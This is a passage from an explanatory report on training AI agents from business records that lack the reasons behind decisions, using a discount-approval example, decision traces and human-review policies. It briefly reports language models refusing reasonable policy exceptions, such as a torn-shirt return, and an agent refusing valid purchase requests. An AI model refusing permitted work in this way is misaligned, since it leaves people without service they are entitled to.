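The majority imitator approves all large customers and refuses all small ones. The payoff is 1 whenever a customer who was promised a discount gets one, or a customer who was not promised one is refused. If D is the imitator's decisions, D alone allows an average payoff of 0.7 per request. Transcripts that reveal every promise raise this to 1, so they add 0.3. If D is the director's decisions, the transcripts add nothing, because she has already used what the calls contained. Together, the two results suggest that she got her information from the calls.

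Guo and colleagues demonstrated their method on chest X-rays and deepfake videos, not on office records. They say it can also handle free text, but warn that the models must be checked on data they were not trained on. That check is especially important for transcripts, where a model could find accidental patterns in a small sample. The company should also exclude calls made after the decision, because a call in which the director tells the account manager that she approved the discount would predict her decision perfectly.

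A company can test for missing reasons by showing the director an old request with one field changed and asking what she would decide. If she would make the same decision after a customer's size is changed from "large" to "small", size was not her reason. If none of the changes affects her decision, or she asks whether anyone has called, the reason is probably outside the record. This test adapts the expert queries that de Haan and colleagues used to train simulated agents. A director's answers are less reliable than a program's because she might describe the policy she thinks she should follow. Changing one field can also create an implausible case, such as a small customer with an enormous order.

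The most direct check is to interview people about a random sample of closed cases, and the study of Microsoft's bugs showed how much this can uncover. For training an agent, the two questions that matter most are what the person knew that is not in the record, and whether they would have decided differently without knowing it. The second question separates reasons that changed the decision from background detail.

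A small sample can be enough to detect a common problem. If 10 percent of a company's decisions depended on an unrecorded reason, a random sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one such decision (1 − 0.9³⁰), compared with 65 percent for a sample of ten. Detecting the problem also depends on people remembering their reasons and being willing to state them. Someone who approved a discount as a favour to a friend may well give the interviewer a more acceptable reason.

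In a supervised live trial, the agent proposes a decision on each new request and a person makes the final one. The person should decide before seeing the agent's proposal, or she may simply agree with it. The company then compares the agent's accuracy in the trial with its accuracy on old records. If the agent relied on the exception code, its accuracy would drop at once, because new requests have no code yet. But an agent that imitates the majority decision scores the same on both, as long as the mix of customers does not change. A gap therefore suggests a misleading field or a change in the cases, but the records can be missing reasons even when there is no gap.

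### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

If a company can't find out whether its records are missing something, *sensitivity analysis* can show how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion drawn from those records.

Suppose an analyst concludes that the director favours large customers, because she approves 60 percent of their requests and only 20 percent of small customers'. Someone objects that an unrecorded fact might explain the difference. Let g be the amount by which that fact raises the probability of approval, and d the difference between the shares of large and small customers to whom it applies. If the fact has the same effect for both sizes, it accounts for a gap of

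g × d.

To explain the whole gap of 40 percentage points, g × d must equal 0.4. The table gives some combinations.

| The fact raises the chance of approval by | It must be more common among large customers by |
|---|---|
| 100 points | 40 points |
| 80 points | 50 points |
| 50 points | 80 points |
| 40 points | 100 points |

A fact that raised the chance of approval by less than 40 points could not explain the 40-point gap, even if it applied to every large customer and no small one. The outage promise, in the first row, raises the chance from 0 to 100 percent. The company made such promises to 60 percent of large customers and 20 percent of small ones, so the promise explains the entire gap and the director does not favour large customers.

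The analyst, who doesn't know about promises, has to judge whether such a strong hidden cause is plausible. Analysts often compare it with the recorded fields. If the strongest field changes the approval rate by 15 points, a hidden cause that changes it by 80 may seem unlikely. But this reasoning fails if the company recorded only minor facts, which may be the case when the form has no field for the reason. Several weaker hidden causes could also combine to have an effect that large.

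A company can use sensitivity analysis to find which conclusions are fragile, but not to detect missing reasons. If a weak hidden cause would be enough to reverse a rule the agent will follow, the company should investigate before deploying the agent.

### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work and to interview people early, before they forget or leave. No study has compared orders, so the order below is a suggestion.

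1. Rebuild each record as it stood before the decision, using the edit history. Run the timing check and remove fields that staff fill in afterwards. Otherwise, these fields will distort every later test.
2. Count identical cases with different decisions, and search their comments for references to conversations.
3. Interview the decision-makers about 30 or so recent cases chosen at random. Show them a few altered cases in the same meeting.
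4. Run ExpertTest if there are only a few fields, close matches, and an outcome that the decision does not affect. If the decision does affect the outcome, use the adapted version and check the result against written comments.
5. If the interviews point to phone calls, transcribe a sample and measure how much the transcripts add.
6. Apply sensitivity analysis to the rules that the agent would follow most often.
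7. Begin a supervised trial, and compare the agent's accuracy with its score on old records.

The interviews and ExpertTest may give conflicting results. If people describe unrecorded reasons but ExpertTest finds nothing, there may be too few informative pairs, or the reasons may have had no bearing on the outcome, as when a decision was made as a favour. If ExpertTest is positive but nobody can name a reason, the decision-makers may be relying on an impression they cannot put into words, or the pairs may be poorly matched. The company can check for poor matches by repeating the test with only its closest pairs.

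## Ways to recover the reason or work without it

A company whose records lack the reasons for decisions can have people record their reasons when they decide, ask them later, or leave some decisions to people. Investors and software companies have most heavily promoted recording reasons at the time of the decision, although this doesn't help with decisions already made.

### Decision traces and context graphs

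In December 2025, Jaya Gupta and Ashu Garg of the venture capital firm Foundation Capital published the essay that describes discounts approved on video calls. They call a full record of one decision a *decision trace*, and a searchable collection of linked traces a *context graph*. In their main example, company policy caps renewal discounts at 10 percent unless someone approves an exception for service problems. An agent proposes 20 percent after finding three serious incidents, an open complaint from a customer threatening to cancel, and a similar exception from the previous quarter. Finance approves the discount, and the sales system stores only "20% discount". A trace would also store everything that led to it.

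The essay is an investor's thesis. Gupta and Garg argue that startups selling agents are best placed to collect traces, because their software does the work and has the inputs at the moment of decision. They think this could produce the next trillion-dollar platforms. They give examples but no measurements. Foundation Capital has invested in Regie, Maximor and PlayerZero, three startups that the essay presents as models, according to Garg's follow-up for the firm, *Context graphs, one month in*.

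Pang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DNative-Twin*, specify more exactly what such a record must contain. They compare two purchase requests that an agent approves. In one case it used a current supplier alert and a successful budget check. In the other the alert was out of date, the budget check timed out, and someone overrode the process informally. To distinguish the two, the record must link each decision to its evidence, the policy in force, the approver, the source of the approver's authority, and the outcome. It must also store the agent's recommendation separately from the approval. For the discount example, a trace might look like this:

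| Part of the trace | Entry for one approval |
|---|---|
| Request | Discount above the cap for a small customer |
| Recommendation | Agent proposes refusal |
| Evidence | Promise to the customer: who made it, when, and for how much |
| Policy | The version of the discount rules in force that day |
| Approver and authority | The director, and the rule that lets her exceed the cap |
| Outcome | Not yet known |

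### Getting a phone call into the trace

In Gupta and Garg's example, the request passes through the agent, which sends it to the approver and stores the reply. Software could save an approval given by chat along with the message. An approval given by phone would need a transcript or a note from someone on the call. The research firm Forrester points out in *We've Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years* that people often settle pricing exceptions in calls, hallways and meetings. Capturing these conversations might mean transcribing everything, which raises difficult questions about governance and workplace culture.

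A trace that omits the real reason for a decision could be more misleading than an approval recorded with no reason. Suppose an agent finds an outage in the incident log and attaches it as evidence for a discount, but the director approves the discount because of a promise she heard about by phone. A later agent could conclude from the trace that outages justify discounts, and give one to every affected customer.

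Garg concedes in the follow-up that software cannot observe people's intentions. He proposes recording the policy, evidence, exception and approver, and inferring the reason from patterns across many cases. This might work for an exception that staff always handle the same way on screen, but not for one that depends on the director's phone calls.

Software can at least detect that something is missing. Under Pang and colleagues' rules, an approval without linked evidence is a "capture failure", so a company could flag it and ask the director the same day. Their experiments also show the limits of linking records. In one test, a tool timed out in 40 simulated cases without leaving a trace in the graph, and a program labelled all 40 harmless because it compared only the graphs. In another, 90 cases should have been marked as unresolved. The program identified none of them from the graph alone,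 60 when it also had the conditions of each run, and all 90 when it had verification results too.

Traces also go out of date. Forrester argues that storing them is easy compared with keeping them accurate, and that companies have struggled for decades to maintain inventories of their own software. Without regular maintenance, agents will learn from precedents that no longer apply. Garg acknowledges the problem, citing a pricing exception approved three years ago under a different finance chief, and says there is no obvious rule for when a precedent expires.

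### Evidence that recorded reasons help

Neither Foundation Capital piece cites a measured benefit. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) provides some independent support for recording reasons. The researchers gave 303 people and a range of language models six scenarios, each with a policy and a possible exception. In one, a shop accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Among the people, 72.7 percent would process the return, while the models, from 2024 and 2025, refused the vast majority of the time.

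The researchers then fine-tuned models on the human answers. Training on yes-or-no decisions brought the models closer to human judgement in some cases, but adding people's explanations worked much better. After training on only 50 explained examples, OpenAI's models also improved on unrelated scenarios. This suggests that a company could benefit from collecting even a few dozen explanations. But the scenarios were hypothetical and stated all the relevant facts, so the models had to learn how people weigh facts, not how to find missing ones.

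In *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, Retinraj (2026) tested a kind of context graph. An agent read records and made plans for 120 computer-generated workflows in procurement, scheduling and resource allocation. A language model then built a graph of which decisions depended on which facts. After each of four changes to the facts, the agent either used the graph to revise only the affected decisions or recalculated everything from all the current facts. The table shows the share of plans that were entirely correct after a change.

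| Model | All facts | Extracted graph | Cost saved by the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.4% | 87.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 73.3% | 10.2% |

The graph often lacked facts that became relevant only later. An agent that found supplier A eligible had no reason to read about suppliers B and C, so the graph contained nothing about them when A became ineligible. Giving the model a list of all available records while it built the graph raised Sol's accuracy to 100 percent on 60 new workflows, but reduced the saving to 4.0 percent. Luna's accuracy reached only 84.8 percent. With a complete and correct graph, both models would have been right at least 98 percent of the time and cost over 40 percent less to run, not counting the cost of producing the graph.

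The workflows had explicit rules and no unrecorded human reasons, but the director's traces could have a similar gap. She might record the promise that settled a request and leave out facts she didn't need that day, such as an unpaid bill that would have mattered without the promise.

### A shared memory for a company's agents

Kirchdorfer and colleagues at the software company SAP Signavio propose an organisational memory that stores rules instead of individual decisions. According to *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* (2026), the research firm Gartner calls the idea an enterprise context layer and expects efforts to use AI agents to fail without one.

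The SAP design works in four steps:

1. Software extracts individual rules from policies and other documents. Each entry states when the rule applies, what it requires, why it exists and where it came from.
2. A program checks each new entry for errors, and for duplicates of existing rules or conflicts with them.
3. A person responsible for that area accepts, edits or rejects the change.
4. When an agent handles a case, it describes the situation and receives only the rules that apply.

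Kirchdorfer and colleagues tested the design on an agent that creates purchase requests. They wrote nine documents for an invented company, five of them about procurement, which together contained 11 rules. They ran ten scenarios four times each. With the memory, the agent acted correctly in 88 percent of runs using GPT-4.1 and 95 percent using Claude Sonnet 4.5. With ordinary document search, the figures were 70 and 80 percent, and with no company information, they were 30 percent for both models.

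Document search failed when a rule was worded very differently from the request. In one case, an employee asked for notebooks without giving a cost centre, which a finance policy required for every purchase. The search did not find that policy, and the agent created the request. The agent with the memory mostly erred by refusing valid requests, because the software had extracted one rule too broadly.

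The researchers did not include a comparison with an agent that reads all the documents, an approach they consider unrealistic for large companies. With nine documents, the comparison would have been easy to run, and Retinraj's results suggest that such an agent might have done better. Every rule in the test was in writing. The design allows for learning from past work, but the test used only documents, so it does not show whether the memory could recover a reason that nobody wrote down.

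### Why stated reasons can be wrong

People tend to record reasons they can defend. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) acknowledges that recorded rationales are often justifications made up afterwards. Garfinkel found a motive for this in the psychiatric clinic he studied, where candid notes could put careers at risk. A motive can be harder to hide when a form asks for a fact that someone can check. "Important relationship" would fit almost any approval, but if the form asks who made a promise and when, someone can check the answer against e-mails or with the customer.

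Menus create a different problem, because busy people may pick the first option that seems acceptable or leave the default in place, as with the mislabelled issue reports. Making a menu mandatory would fill the gaps without making the answers more accurate. Removing the default would probably help, as would adding an "other" option and regularly reviewing what people enter there for reasons that belong on the menu. If one reason suddenly accounts for most approvals, the company should check whether staff have learned that it gets requests through.

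Experts also cannot state everything they know. A physician may notice that a patient looks ill without being able to say why. A language model can write guides from experts' behaviour. These can help when the behaviour reveals the skill, as in the tutoring study, but not when the missing part is a private fact. The company can often still use an expert's judgement without an explanation by sending her the kinds of cases where her judgement has proved valuable.

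### Asking for the reason later

For past decisions, the company should first ask about cases that go against the recorded pattern. In the discount example, these are the 100 approvals for small customers and the 200 refusals of large ones. The approvals are likely to reveal more. If the director explains ten of them, she can't point to the customers' size and will have to mention the promises. If she is asked why a large customer got a discount, she might say it was a major account, which sounds plausible but would mislead the agent. The company should still ask about some ordinary cases to find out whether the same fact was present in those too.

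Asking people for their reasons should start with recent decisions, while those involved are still available. Aranda and Venolia's study of Microsoft bugs did not measure how fast people forget. A director who handles 1,000 requests a year decides about four every working day, so she may confuse routine ones within days but remember a furious customer for months. If she has forgotten a case, she may infer a reason from the record. Her answer is then little better than a language model's answer from the same record, although it will seem more trustworthy because she made the decision.

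An agent can also ask before it acts. If it would otherwise approve every request from a large customer and refuse every request from a small one, a truthful answer about promises would prevent a mistake in 40 percent of large customers' requests and 20 percent of small customers' requests. Asking "Did anyone promise this customer a discount?" gets the deciding fact, while "May I approve this?" gets a decision without the reason. But the agent can only ask about promises once someone has discovered that they matter, so a company needs to interview its staff before it can write good questions for an agent. Account managers may also have an incentive to say yes, since discounts help them sell, so the agent should ask for details that someone can check.

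Recent tests give agents little reason to ask for missing context. The Era by Eon benchmark counted declining to answer as wrong. Kirchdorfer and colleagues scored whether the agent created the right purchase request or held back, but not whether it asked the employee for the missing cost centre. In one of DiSorbo and colleagues' scenarios, a friend has asked for flour costing no more than $10, and the shop charges $10.01. GPT-4o decided not to buy the flour and to tell the friend the price. A person could have called the friend from the shop, but the scenario required a yes or no. These results don't show how well agents would choose questions if they could ask.

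### Choosing which cases to leave to people

When nobody can state the reason, a company can still find out where a person's judgement is useful. Alur and colleagues turned their method of grouping similar cases into a rule for dividing the work:

1. Form groups of cases that models of a chosen type cannot tell apart.
2. In each group, check whether people's past decisions still predict the outcome.
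3. For each group, choose between making the same decision every time and leaving each case to a person.

They prove that human judgement improves predictions wherever the second step finds a strong enough link. Let Y be the outcome and D the person's decision, both coded as 0 or 1. Within a group,

error using D + 4 × Cov(Y, D)² ≤ error of any model of the chosen type + 2α.

The errors are average squared errors, and α limits how much such a model can still distinguish within the group. The first error comes from a simple formula that predicts Y from D.

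In the discount example, recorded size splits the customers into two groups. Y is 1 if the company owes the customer a discount. Among large customers, the best prediction from size alone is 0.6 for everyone, with an error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The director's decisions, D, predict Y perfectly, so their error is 0. The covariance is 0.24 and α is 0, so the formula gives 0 + 4 × 0.24² ≈ 0.23, which is below 0.24. If she decided by mood or did favours unrelated to promises, the covariance would be about zero and the company would have no reason to send her these requests.

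With two groups and three options for each (approve all, refuse all, or ask the director), there are nine possible policies. The table shows the four that use the better fixed decision for any group the director doesn't review.

| Large customers | Small customers | Right decisions | Requests she reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all | Refuse all | 700 | 0 |
| Approve all | Director decides | 800 | 500 |
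| Director decides | Refuse all | 900 | 500 |
| Director decides | Director decides | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Alur and colleagues applied the method to patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Their seven groups allowed 3⁷ = 2,187 policies, which they evaluated on 724 patients not used to form the groups. One policy left physicians only the group where their judgement added the most, and automated 86 percent of decisions. It would have admitted 53.6 percent of the patients who turned out not to need admission, compared with 77.0 percent for the physicians.

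This policy would also have admitted only 97.4 percent of the patients who needed care, while clinical guidelines recommend at least 99 percent. A more cautious policy, which automatically admitted everyone in the highest-risk group, matched the physicians' results exactly but automated only 7.6 percent of decisions. The figures for the first policy may be somewhat optimistic, because when so many policies are compared on the same 724 patients, some will do well by chance. Using physicians' judgement in all seven groups did not significantly reduce the average prediction error, so the benefit depends on using it in the right cases.

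Like ExpertTest, the method needs outcomes that the decision does not change.

### The costs of review and delay

Deciding which requests a person should review depends on the cost of mistakes and reviews, as well as the number of mistakes prevented. In an invented example, a discount given without a promise costs the company $300, a broken promise costs $1,000, and each review takes $50 of the director's time. Without review, 40 percent of large customers get a discount nobody promised, at an average cost of $120 per request. Among small customers, 20 percent don't get a discount they were promised, at an average cost of $200 per request. Both averages exceed the $50 cost of a review, so reviewing both groups is worthwhile.

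Now suppose that waiting for the director costs another $100 per request, because customers put off signing. Each review then costs $150, which is more than the company would save on a large customer but less than it would save on a small one. The company should send her only the small customers' requests, although reviewing the large ones would prevent twice as many mistakes.

Delays are likely to be longest when review matters most. After an outage, promises and requests arrive together. If 100 requests come in on one day and the director can review ten a day, the last customer waits two working weeks. Working faster may make her decisions worse, as evidence from the Chinese small-business lender suggests: loan officers' changes there were less profitable in busy periods.

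Automating some requests can also cut off the information that made human judgement valuable. Account managers phone the director with this information because she makes the decisions. If an agent refuses all requests from small customers, a manager who has made a promise to one needs a way to send the request to the director before the refusal goes out.

The division of work also needs regular checks. Suppose the director reviews requests from large customers and the agent refuses those from small ones, but next year's outages hit mainly small customers, so that 300 of the 500 small customers have a promise. The share of right decisions would fall from 90 to 70 percent. If the director also reviewed a random 5 percent of small customers' requests, she would see 25 and approve about 15, compared with the five expected from the old pattern.
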